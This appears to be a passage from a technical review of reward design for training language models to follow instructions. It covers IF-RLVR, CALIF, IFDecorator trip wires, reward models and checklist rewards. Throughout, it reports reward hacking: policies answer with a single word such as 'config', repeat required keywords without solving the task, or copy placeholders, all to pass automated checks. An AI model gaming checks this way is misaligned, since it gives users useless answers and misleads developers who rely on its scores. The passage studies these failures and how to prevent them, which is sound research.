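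Shortening responses makes sense because a shorter response has fewer chances to break many kinds of constraint. One prompt asks for an explanation of a Python function and forbids using any word more than five times. The starting policy wrote a decent short explanation that passed. After IF-RLVR, the policy's whole response was "config", which also passed.

On prompts like this one, where the policy passed the checks both before and after IF-RLVR, quality fell by 1.26 points on average. Where it failed before and passed after, quality fell by 2.05 points. Some of the 2.05-point drop may be unavoidable, since a hard constraint can rule out the best answer to a request. The 1.26-point drop is harder to excuse, because the starting policy had already satisfied the same constraints with better answers.

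In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) found the same behavior when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain prompts with an almost all-or-nothing reward, which was 1 if a response met every constraint and 1/256 otherwise. The median response on held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390. By then, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8. Yoon and colleagues used partial credit, so neither way of combining the checks seems to prevent the problem.

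Responses don't always get shorter. Pyatkin and colleagues show an example in which a model is asked to solve a math problem about a flower shop under constraints that include writing at least 972 words, including four keywords, and using the word "interview" at least five times. The model repeats the required words in bold over and over and never attempts the problem.

### Losses on other benchmarks

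If IF-RLVR taught models to follow instructions in general, scores should also rise on benchmarks with broader requirements. Yoon and colleagues tested this with nine metrics from AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench in each of the five settings. IF-RLVR improved on the starting policy in only 14 of the 45 comparisons.

| Starting policy | Metrics improved by IF-RLVR, out of 9 | ComplexBench utility before | ComplexBench utility after |
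|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 51.1 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 3 | 54.9 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 60.3 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 6 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 2 | 58.9 | 50.0 |

IF-RLVR lowered the ComplexBench scores for utility (how useful and accurate the answers are), word usage and meaning in every setting. The only ComplexBench score it raised was format, the one closest to the training constraints.

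The damage was much smaller with thinking. The two thinking policies improved in 9 of 18 comparisons and the other three in 5 of 27. Perhaps planning before answering makes it easier to satisfy a constraint and still answer the request. But the thinking runs also used a higher learning rate and allowed longer responses, and five settings are too few to be confident. These counts also don't reflect the size of each difference, and a few are within the noise. One of the 14 improvements is a rise from 3.08 to 3.09.

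Goldstein and colleagues' results are similar but less dramatic. Their IFTrain run gained 16.0 points on IFBench but lost 1.8 on AdvancedIF and 0.8 on ComplexBench.

The largest published drop outside these benchmarks may be on AlpacaEval 2, where the win rate of Pyatkin and colleagues' Tülu model fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. Most AlpacaEval queries have no checkable constraints, so the model seems to have kept the behavior it learned in training even on requests where that behavior would earn no reward.

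### How far to trust the quality scores

Language models scored quality in nearly all of these results, and they may exaggerate the loss for two reasons. Yoon and colleagues' judge rates helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, and it may share the usual bias toward longer answers. It also rates the response against the request with its constraints removed, following a procedure from Pyatkin and colleagues. A thoughtful answer that obeys a tight word limit could therefore lose points for depth even though the user asked for brevity.

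Other evidence doesn't depend on a judge. Word counts show that the answers got shorter. For Qwen3-1.7B without thinking, the average log-likelihood per token given the request alone fell from −1.50 to −5.91, which means the geometric mean of the token probabilities fell from about 22% to 0.3%. The answer "config" also plainly doesn't explain a function. The exact number of points lost is uncertain, but judge bias alone is unlikely to account for the decline.

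### Adding a preference reward model

Pyatkin and colleagues noticed the problem in their own models and tried adding a reward model, which scores how good the response is as a whole. If $V$ is the reward from the checks and $S$ the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

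The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score over a large set of responses. Training a Tülu model this way for 1,100 steps gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 31.6%, which recovers most of the loss. IFEval accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 81.1% before training and 92.2% with checks alone. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the result as slightly lower on instruction following, but that understates the drop on IFBench, where the model scored 30% and kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points that training with checks alone had added.

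The formula may be one reason for the large drop. A response above the threshold gets 1.5 more than one below it. If $V$ is the share of constraints met, the checks can add at most 1. A well-written response that meets one constraint in five would then score 1.2, while a poor one that meets all five would score 0.5. A poor response that meets one in five would score −0.3, less than a response that meets none. If $V$ is a count of constraints, the checks matter much more. The paper doesn't specify which, so this explanation is tentative.

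### Checking intent and setting traps

Guo and colleagues' method, IFDecorator, uses the quality signal to block the reward rather than add to it. Its IntentCheck module prompts a language model to identify the instruction's actual intent and judge whether the response fulfills it. The prompt covers the response's fit with the instruction, its logic, its suitability for the type of task and its safety, and a failure on any of these results in a "no". The policy gets a reward of 1 if the response passes IntentCheck and every other check, and 0 otherwise. The other checks include both programs and judge-scored criteria.

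To measure hacking separately from the reward, Guo and colleagues wrote trap prompts, which they call trip wires. These are instructions that tempt a model to cheat in recognizable ways, such as:

- copying a placeholder like "[name]" instead of filling it in
- writing dummy list entries
- repeating a character or word to reach a required count
- copying section markers without writing the sections

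The hack rate is the share of trap prompts where a program finds at least one of these patterns. The policy never gets a reward based on the traps, so training can't teach it to avoid detection.

With program checks as the only reward, the hack rate peaked at 65.7%. Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck cut the rate from 14.5% to 7.6% in their full method. A 7-billion-parameter judge also reduced hacking substantially, and a 32-billion-parameter judge reduced it slightly more. Without IntentCheck, the IFEval score was 90.0%, higher than the full method's score with either a 7-billion-parameter policy (83.7%) or a 32-billion-parameter one (87.4%). So at least some of the highest IFEval scores come from policies that hack the reward.

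The trap prompts can only detect the kinds of cheating the researchers thought of. A one-word answer like "config" contains no placeholder or repetition, so it would probably go unnoticed. IntentCheck also may not fully protect the substance of answers. The 7-billion-parameter policy's overall FollowBench score rose from 52.0% to 56.1%, but its score on content constraints fell from 57.6% to 48.8%. That category appears to have only about 25 prompts per level, so the fall could be partly noise.

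### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

An option that takes less compute is to strengthen the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting from its frozen copy. This penalty needs no judge or additional model, but Guo and colleagues found that hacking stayed high without IntentCheck even when they added a KL penalty.

Yoon and colleagues tested seven strengths of the penalty on Qwen3-1.7B and found a tradeoff between quality and constraint satisfaction. A coefficient of 0.05 brought quality back to its starting value of 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%. The penalty compares how the two versions of the policy respond to the full prompt, including the constraints, so it discourages the changes needed to satisfy constraints along with the harmful ones.

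### CALIF's likelihood band

The diagnosis from Bayes' rule suggests rewarding $p(y \mid x)$ directly. For a response of $|y|$ tokens, Yoon and colleagues measure it as the average log-likelihood per token under the frozen copy, given the request without the constraints:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Adding a bonus that grows with a response's likelihood led to a new exploit, in which the policy learned to repeat itself. Repetitive text is very predictable, so it has a high likelihood. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens. Only 18% of adjacent token pairs were unique, down from 71% before training, and quality fell to 1.91, lower than with the checks alone.

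Their proposed method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards likelihood only within a band. Before training, the frozen copy writes one response to the full prompt and one to the request alone. The average log-likelihood of each, always given the request alone, sets the lower bound $\ell_0$ and the upper bound $\ell_1$ for that prompt. During training, the reward is

$$r_{\text{CALIF}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{ver}} & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r_{\text{ver}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{ver}} > 0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

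where $r_{\text{ver}}$ is the share of constraints met, $\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{ver}} > 0]$ is 1 if the response meets at least one of them and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. A response that meets four of five constraints earns 0.8 below the band, 0.9 inside it and nothing above it. (If the lower bound comes out above the upper one, there is no band, and responses keep their ordinary reward up to $\ell_1$.) CALIF needs no additional model, since most training runs already keep the frozen copy in memory, and it adds at most one pass through that copy per response.

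These are the results on IFBench for Qwen3-1.7B without thinking:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Quality (1–10) | Average log-likelihood | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checks alone | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks and direct likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
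| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Removing the lower bound makes the policy as bad as one trained on checks alone. Removing the upper bound does less damage, but responses get longer and quality drops by half a point. The method isn't very sensitive to which two responses set the bounds. Yoon and colleagues got similar results with wider and narrower bands estimated from eight responses of each kind.

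A bonus of 0.1 has such a large effect, even though a single constraint is worth at least 0.2, probably because standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If all responses in a group meet the same number of constraints, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and the division scales that difference up to a full-sized advantage. With half of the group inside the band and half below it, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.001. This fits the paper's finding that quality held up at every bonus size from 0.001 to 1.

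Across all five settings, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64%, while quality rose slightly, from 4.51 to 4.59. It improved on the starting policy in 40 of the 45 comparisons on the broader benchmarks. Utility on ComplexBench stayed within a point of its starting value in every setting, so CALIF mostly preserved the usefulness of answers rather than improving it. On prompts that went from failing to passing, quality fell by 0.28 points, compared with 2.05 for the checks alone.

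CALIF gives up some constraint satisfaction. It gained 7.7 points on IFBench, about 43% of the 18.0 points gained with the checks alone. Some of the difference presumably comes from responses that pass the checks in ways no user would want, but the results don't show how much. A developer who reports only IFBench scores would still have a reason to prefer the checks alone.

### A bonus from a judge

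Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with a bonus of the same size from a language-model judge. A response earned the bonus if it met at least one constraint and scored above the judge's average score on the training data. They first used the starting policy as the judge, then a stronger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Starting policy | Bonus | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Quality (1–10) | FollowBench hard satisfaction rate (%) |
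|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | CALIF | 29.8 | 5.23 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Self-judge | 28.1 | 4.64 | 60.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Stronger judge | 26.9 | 5.43 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | CALIF | 43.3 | 4.95 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | Self-judge | 39.3 | 5.23 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | Stronger judge | 41.0 | 5.32 | 66.1 |

Training with the stronger judge produced the highest quality ratings for both policies. However, the training judge used the same prompt as the judge that rated the final responses, so a judge bonus should look best on this metric. On FollowBench, training with the stronger judge left both policies below their starting scores of 65.3% and 67.7%. CALIF beat both judge bonuses on 10 of 11 metrics for Tülu and 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B.

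One possible reason is that the judge's threshold is the same for every prompt, while CALIF's bounds adapt to each one. On a prompt where even a good response scores below average, the judge bonus gives the policy no incentive to improve. A judge with prompt-specific thresholds might do better, but the paper doesn't test one. Policies can also learn to exploit a judge, a separate problem from exploiting a program.

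### Putting the request into the checks

Goldstein and colleagues instead turn the content of the answer into constraints. The tasks in their training set, LIFT-Train, are to write documents on given topics. Most tasks come with an outline, and individual sections have their own requirements. Programs check requirements like language and keyword counts, and a language model judges whether a section covers the content it should. For tasks with an outline, following it counts for 10% of the reward and everything else for 90%.

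Qwen2.5-7B trained on this data didn't collapse into short answers. Its median response stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and none of its high-scoring responses had fewer than 30 words. Documents are usually longer than chat answers, so the comparison with IFTrain favors LIFT-Train. A version without outlines, whose prompts look more like IFTrain's, also avoided the collapse, which is better evidence that the content requirements helped. But the model improved only slightly at following instructions elsewhere, gaining 0.8 points on IFBench, 0.9 on AdvancedIF and 0.3 on ComplexBench.

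A response that meets every formatting constraint without real content could still earn a substantial part of the reward, though not all of it. Goldstein and colleagues write that such a response earns almost nothing, but under their scoring rules the 90% includes program checks on keywords, letter case and emoji as well as content. The judge is also lenient. Human annotators reviewed 305 of its decisions and found 78 responses that didn't meet the requirement, 45 of which the judge had accepted.

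## Reward models and judges that score the whole response

A reward model or language-model judge scores the whole response, so it can penalize an answer like "config" that passes the programmatic checks. It can also account for tone and audience, which programs can't. But its single score reflects many qualities, so meeting the instruction's constraints may count for less than lively wording.

### Training a reward model

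To build a reward model, developers usually start from a language model that they have already finetuned and make it output one number instead of a next word. They train it on preference pairs, each with an instruction, a chosen response and a rejected one. The preferences often come from another language model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models on two public collections of preference pairs. GPT-4o picked the chosen responses in the larger collection, which has 270,000 pairs.

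The standard method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability of preference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_w)}}{e^{r(x, y_w)} + e^{r(x, y_l)}}$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to instruction $x$, $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of

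$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x, y_l) - r(x, y_w)}\right)$$

over all pairs. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen response is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. (The DPO loss has the same form, with the policy's log probability ratios in place of the scores.)

This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same instruction. Adding 10 to every score for one instruction does not change the loss, so a score of 25 may be good for one instruction and poor for another. This is a weakness of Pyatkin and colleagues' combined reward, which compares the reward model's score with the same threshold of 7 on every prompt.

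A preference pair also doesn't record why one response was chosen over the other. If a lively explanation of the sky beats a flat one despite containing commas, the reward model has to learn from many other pairs that commas matter only when the instruction prohibits them.

A multi-objective reward model makes some of the reasons explicit. ArmoRM, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, predicts separate ratings for a fixed set of qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second small network reads the instruction and decides how much each quality should count. In simplified form, the score is

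$$r(x, y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, r_k(x, y)$$

where $r_k$ is the rating for quality $k$ and $g_k(x)$ its weight for this instruction. The weights can change from a safety question to a coding question, but the list of qualities can't. No entry on the list stands for "contains no commas", so a broken constraint can only lower the score through a general quality like correctness.

### Prompting a judge

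A judge needs only a prompt describing what to rate, not preference data. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* tests two such prompts, both with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge.

One prompt instructs the judge to give a single score from 0 to 100. It is nearly identical to the paper's prompt for scoring checklist items, which tells the judge to consider whether the response meets the specific requests, stays on topic and has a suitable tone. The checklist prompt also defines scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and requires a 0 if the response contains a critical error. The judge scores each response 25 times, and the scores are averaged to reduce noise.

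The other prompt follows UltraFeedback (Cui et al., 2023). The judge rates each response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, and the reward is the average. With whole-number ratings, the average can take only 17 values, so ties are likely. Instruction following is only a quarter of the score, so a response that loses 2 points for breaking a length limit can recover them by gaining 1 point each on helpfulness and truthfulness, perhaps because the extra length let it explain more.

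### Tied scores and arbitrary differences

Viswanathan and colleagues show how much scores for the same responses can differ. Their reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, ranked fourth on the RewardBench leaderboard in July 2025.

| Instruction | Response | Skywork reward model | Single-score judge | Judge with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish | Correct translation | 25.5 | 100 | 95.2 |
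| Same | Gibberish in several languages | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Make a sentence with "dense" | Sentence about a dense forest | 33.1 | 100 | 97.3 |
| Same | Sentence about dense vegetation on a forest floor | 8.0 | 100 | 96.6 |
| Explain how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service | Coherent explanation | 77.2 | 100 | 83.6 |
| Same | Text that breaks off into disjointed Chinese | 0 | 0 | 13.6 |

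The single-score judge gave both the gibberish and the correct translation 100. Because each score averages 25 samples, practically every sample must have been 100, so more sampling wouldn't have fixed the mistake. The Skywork model detected both garbled responses but scored two acceptable sentences 25 points apart.

Suppose a GRPO group consists of two responses, the correct translation and the gibberish. If both score 100, both advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the scores of two responses differ at all, the advantages are +1 and −1. With the Skywork scores, GRPO therefore pushes the policy as strongly toward one acceptable sentence over another as toward a translation over gibberish.

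Larger groups can fail in a worse way. Suppose the policy writes four sentences for the "dense" instruction. The first two are the ones in the table, the third is also acceptable, and the fourth is well written but leaves out the word "dense". The scores for the last two are invented.

| Response | Judge | Advantage | Reward model | Advantage | Contains "dense" | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
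| First acceptable sentence | 100 | 0 | 33.1 | +1.14 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Second acceptable sentence | 100 | 0 | 8.0 | −1.51 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Third acceptable sentence | 100 | 0 | 20.0 | −0.24 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Well written, without "dense" | 100 | 0 | 28.0 | +0.60 | 0 | −1.73 |

Training on these scores reinforces the only response that breaks the instruction and discourages two that follow it. If such differences were random, they would mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts and only slow learning. But if they reflect a consistent preference for certain wording, they add up, and the policy drifts toward that wording. Near-tied scores can also mislead training, because GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which can turn sampling noise into a full-sized advantage.

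In their DPO runs with the reward models, Viswanathan and colleagues kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest score differences. This removes near-ties, but it keeps pairs with large score differences even when those differences come from gibberish or style.

Three chosen examples can't show how common these problems are, and the Skywork model did better on a broader test. RewardBench 2 includes a set of questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right answers. The same Skywork model scored 82.6 out of 100 on this set, so it doesn't generally put large gaps between equally good answers, at least when they are short and factual. Malik and colleagues also confirm that judges produce ties. When they asked language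 models to rate responses from 1 to 10, the models tended to give several candidates the same rating.

### High accuracy, poor training

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of cases in which it scores the better response higher. RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues published in 2024, does this with 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Viswanathan and colleagues ran their checklist scores on it next to the two reward models:

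| Reward source | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (27B) | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |
| Checklist scores | 80.7 | 71.4 | 88.5 |

On ordinary chat, ArmoRM also beat the checklist scores, 96.9 to 90.0. The checklist scores beat only ArmoRM, and only on Chat Hard, which contains adversarial examples. Yet of these three sources, only the checklist scores improved the trained policy on all five of the paper's instruction-following benchmarks. The RewardBench comparison somewhat understates the checklists' accuracy, because the researchers generated those checklists without the sample responses they used for the training data.

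*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

One likely reason is that RewardBench hardly tests this skill. Its categories cover general chat, refusals, and reasoning tasks such as telling correct code from buggy code. RewardBench 2 adds a category of 160 prompts for precise instruction following. Each prompt includes a constraint from the same set that IFBench uses, and comes with one response that satisfies the constraint and three that don't. All four responses come from the same model, which keeps their general quality similar. Random guessing would get 25% right. The Skywork model in Viswanathan and colleagues' experiments scored 40.3% on this category, compared with 94.2% on safety and 93.2% on telling relevant answers from off-topic ones. A reward model with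 these scores can rank high on a leaderboard and still miss most broken constraints.

More data and larger models didn't solve this in Malik and colleagues' training runs. Across their combinations of starting model and preference data, the best reward models scored between 31.9% and 45.0% on precise instruction following, and the 70-billion-parameter model with the highest overall score got 41.9%. By mid-2025, a newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had reached 66.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, had reached 61.9%.

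### Choosing responses and training on them

A reward model can also be used without training the language model further, by picking the best of several responses (best-of-N sampling). Malik and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from a finetuned 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and had 113 reward models each pick one. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the average quality of their picks on seven benchmarks well, with a correlation of 0.87, although the correlation was weaker on IFEval.

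Training gave a different result. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tülu 3 policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm related to GRPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine general benchmarks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, familiar prompts, moderate to high accuracy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
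| Built on Tülu 3, familiar prompts, low accuracy | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

"Familiar prompts" means the reward model's training data included preferences on the same prompts as the PPO run. A very inaccurate reward model did harm, but above a score of about 50, further accuracy made no visible difference. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.9, was also the best at picking responses, but using it as a training reward raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy.

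This could explain some of the gap in Viswanathan and colleagues' results. Their policy and their checklist judge are both Qwen2.5 models, while the Skywork reward model is based on Gemma and ArmoRM on Llama. But the single-score judge was the same Qwen2.5 model and gave mixed results, so a shared origin isn't enough to guarantee consistent results. Malik and colleagues' finding is also based on only one policy and three mismatched reward models.

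### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why accuracy can't be the whole story. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while many training methods also depend on how far apart they are. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which for an instruction $x$ and a policy $\pi$ is

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\left(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\right)^2\right]$$

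or half the expected squared difference between the scores of two responses that the policy might write. If a judge gives 100 to everything the policy is likely to write, the variance is zero.

Razin and colleagues prove that the expected reward can only rise slowly when the variance is low. The time it takes to rise by a given amount is at least proportional to $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$, where the variance is averaged over the training prompts at the start of training. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows by a factor of 10. The bound also applies to the true quality of the responses, not just the reward model's score.

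A reward model could rank every pair of responses correctly and still teach slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses that the policy is likely to write. A much less accurate one can do better, at least for a while, if it gives a clearly higher score to one good response that the policy already produces sometimes. And because the variance depends on the policy's responses, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. (The proofs of these comparisons use a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response.)

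To test the theory, the researchers used ArmoRM as a substitute for true human preferences. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labeled by ArmoRM, varying the share of pairs that came from the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but low variance. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each reward model. The compressed version raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first two epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward more than ArmoRM's own scores did.

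After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and a broader accuracy measure was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, since there were only a handful of reward models and the squeezed one was built to combine perfect accuracy with slow learning. Longer training also favored accuracy, because true reward leveled off sooner and could fall with the imperfect reward models.

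In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score gave rewards with the highest variance for every policy. Training increased this model's rewards the most, but the true reward didn't rise correspondingly. High variance helps policies learn faster to increase the reward model's rewards, whether or not the true reward also rises.

How much low variance matters depends on the update rule. Razin and colleagues' main experiments used RLOO, which compares each response's score with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which enlarges small differences within a group and should weaken the effect unless the scores are exactly tied. Razin and colleagues say their conclusions also carry over to GRPO, which they tried in some experiments. Squeezing the scores together without reordering them could affect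 DPO's update only by changing which pairs pass a filter. Viswanathan and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues' work as consistent with their own results, but they trained with DPO, so low variance probably isn't the main reason the reward models did worse in their experiments.

### Judges that reason first

A generative reward model is a language model trained to write its verdict as text, often after reasoning. Reasoning should make the model more accurate, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tests whether it also improves training.

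The judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, trained to choose the better of two short stories. Answer-only judges learned by imitation to output just the verdict. Reasoning judges wrote out their thinking first and were trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for a correct verdict. The correct verdicts came from a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. Each smaller judge was then used to train story-writing policies through online DPO, which draws new pairs of stories from the current policy throughout training. The 32-billion-parameter judge compared the resulting stories.

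On a fixed set of story pairs, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size. But training with the answer-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. Those policies' peak ratings were 126 Elo points higher on average, which corresponds to winning about 67% of direct comparisons. Accuracy did not always predict policy quality even among versions of the same reasoning judge. In one test, a version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

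Larger judges generally helped, even when they were bigger than the policy. In the paper's fit, each doubling of the judge's size added 136 Elo points with answer-only judges and 116 with reasoning judges. Doubling the policy's size added 176 and 119 points, respectively. These "scaling laws" have six coefficients fitted to only 16 training runs, so they describe this experiment and may not predict others.

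The result also doesn't show that reasoning itself is harmful, because the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format. The reference judge was also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it might favor policies trained with similar judges. When the researchers had a different Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, the answer-only side won 42, close to an even split. Highly rated stories could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only run began with the same line.

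This work strengthens the case against choosing a reward model for instruction following by accuracy alone, but it doesn't settle whether a judge should reason first. Raychev and colleagues didn't test whether reasoning helps more with instructions than it did with fiction. It could, because a judge can verify requirements such as a word limit or a required order of sections, and stories have few requirements that can be verified.

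Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, give the reasoning more structure. Their judge selects the criteria that apply to an instruction from a shared collection of rubrics, checklists, reference answers and programs. It then gathers evidence on each criterion and combines the results into one reward. They report that this consistently beat ordinary judges at picking responses and as a reward in reinforcement learning, and they attribute the improvement to the structured procedure rather than the additional context or tools. Because Skill-RM judges each criterion separately, its gains are weak evidence that reasoning toward a single overall verdict helps.

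## Turning an instruction into a checklist reward

A judge that scores a whole response at once must infer which requirements matter, and the single-score judge described above scored a gibberish translation 100 out of 100. Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), the method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, first turns the instruction into a checklist of requirements, then has a judge score the response on one item at a time.

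### Writing the checklist

Viswanathan and colleagues built WildChecklists, a dataset of 130,000 WildChat instructions with a checklist for each. They left out conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the checklists and later judged the responses.

The researchers compared two ways of writing a checklist. In the direct method, the model reads only the instruction and lists its requirements. In the candidate-based method, four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, first answer the instruction. The large model reads these answers, which vary in quality, and lists the ways a response could fail. It also gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. WildChecklists uses the candidate-based method.

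For the request to make a sentence with the word "dense", the checklist has two items: whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (75). The checklist for the question about dyspraxia and incident command in the fire service has five: the response should explain the effect (100), flow logically (90), cover several effects (80), leave out irrelevant information (75) and be concise (75). The user didn't explicitly ask for the last four. Items like these let the reward cover qualities that most users take for granted, but they can penalize a long answer the user would have welcomed.

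Viswanathan and colleagues wanted checklists to cover most aspects of quality and to follow naturally from the instruction. They also wanted each item to be objective and test only one thing, which makes grading easier. They cite earlier evidence that rewarding a bad response often does more harm in reinforcement learning than failing to reward a good one.

Generated checklists, which in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) mostly have five to eight items, don't always meet these standards. The paper illustrates common faults with the instruction "Write exactly three bullet points about Paris. Do not use the word 'travel'." An item on whether the response is engaging is spurious because the instruction doesn't require that. An item on whether the response "mentions Paris and uses three bullet points" combines two requirements, so a "no" doesn't show which one the response failed. Other checklists omit a constraint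 or split one too finely.

### Scoring each item

The judge reads the instruction, the response and one item, and returns a number from 0 to 100. As with the single-score judge, the final score is the mean of 25 samples. The grading prompt includes an example of how to keep items separate. In it, a user wants a vegan substitute for meat, with an explanation that is both factually detailed and funny. A response with plenty of facts but no humor can still score 100 on the item about factual detail.

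Language models are unreliable at counting letters or checking for keywords, so RLCF also uses programs. The 72-billion-parameter model writes a Python function for an item only if it is certain that the function can check the item exactly. For example, it can write one to detect Arabic characters, but it shouldn't write one to check whether a course outline includes two midterms and a final exam, because exams can be described in many ways. To encourage caution, the prompt includes the claim that a reliable human expert will handle everything else, although the judge actually does. Unlike AutoIF, RLCF doesn't use test cases to filter out bad programs.

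A program's result counts as 100 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and RLCF averages it with the judge's mean. If $s_j$ is the resulting score on item $j$ and $w_j$ is the item's weight, the response's score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Consider the sky instruction without its length limit. The weights and scores below are invented:

| Item | Weight | Response A: judge | Response A: program | Response A: item score | Response B: judge | Response B: program | Response B: item score |
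|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the sky is blue | 100 | 95 | – | 95 | 70 | – | 70 |
| Suits a ten-year-old | 75 | 60 | – | 60 | 60 | – | 60 |
| Contains no commas | 100 | 80 | fail | 40 | 90 | pass | 95 |

Response A contains a comma that the judge mostly missed. The program's 0 brings its score on that item down from 80 to 40, so its total is

$$\frac{100 \times 95 + 75 \times 60 + 100 \times 40}{275} = 65.5$$

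Response B scores 76.4 and wins. With the judge alone, response A would have won by 80.0 to 74.5.

Other scores can outweigh the program's result, however. If response B's explanation had scored below 40 instead of 70, response A would have won despite its comma. Viswanathan and colleagues define a checklist so that an acceptable response must satisfy every item, but their weighted mean gives partial credit, so high scores on some items can make up for a failure on another.

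### From scores to training pairs

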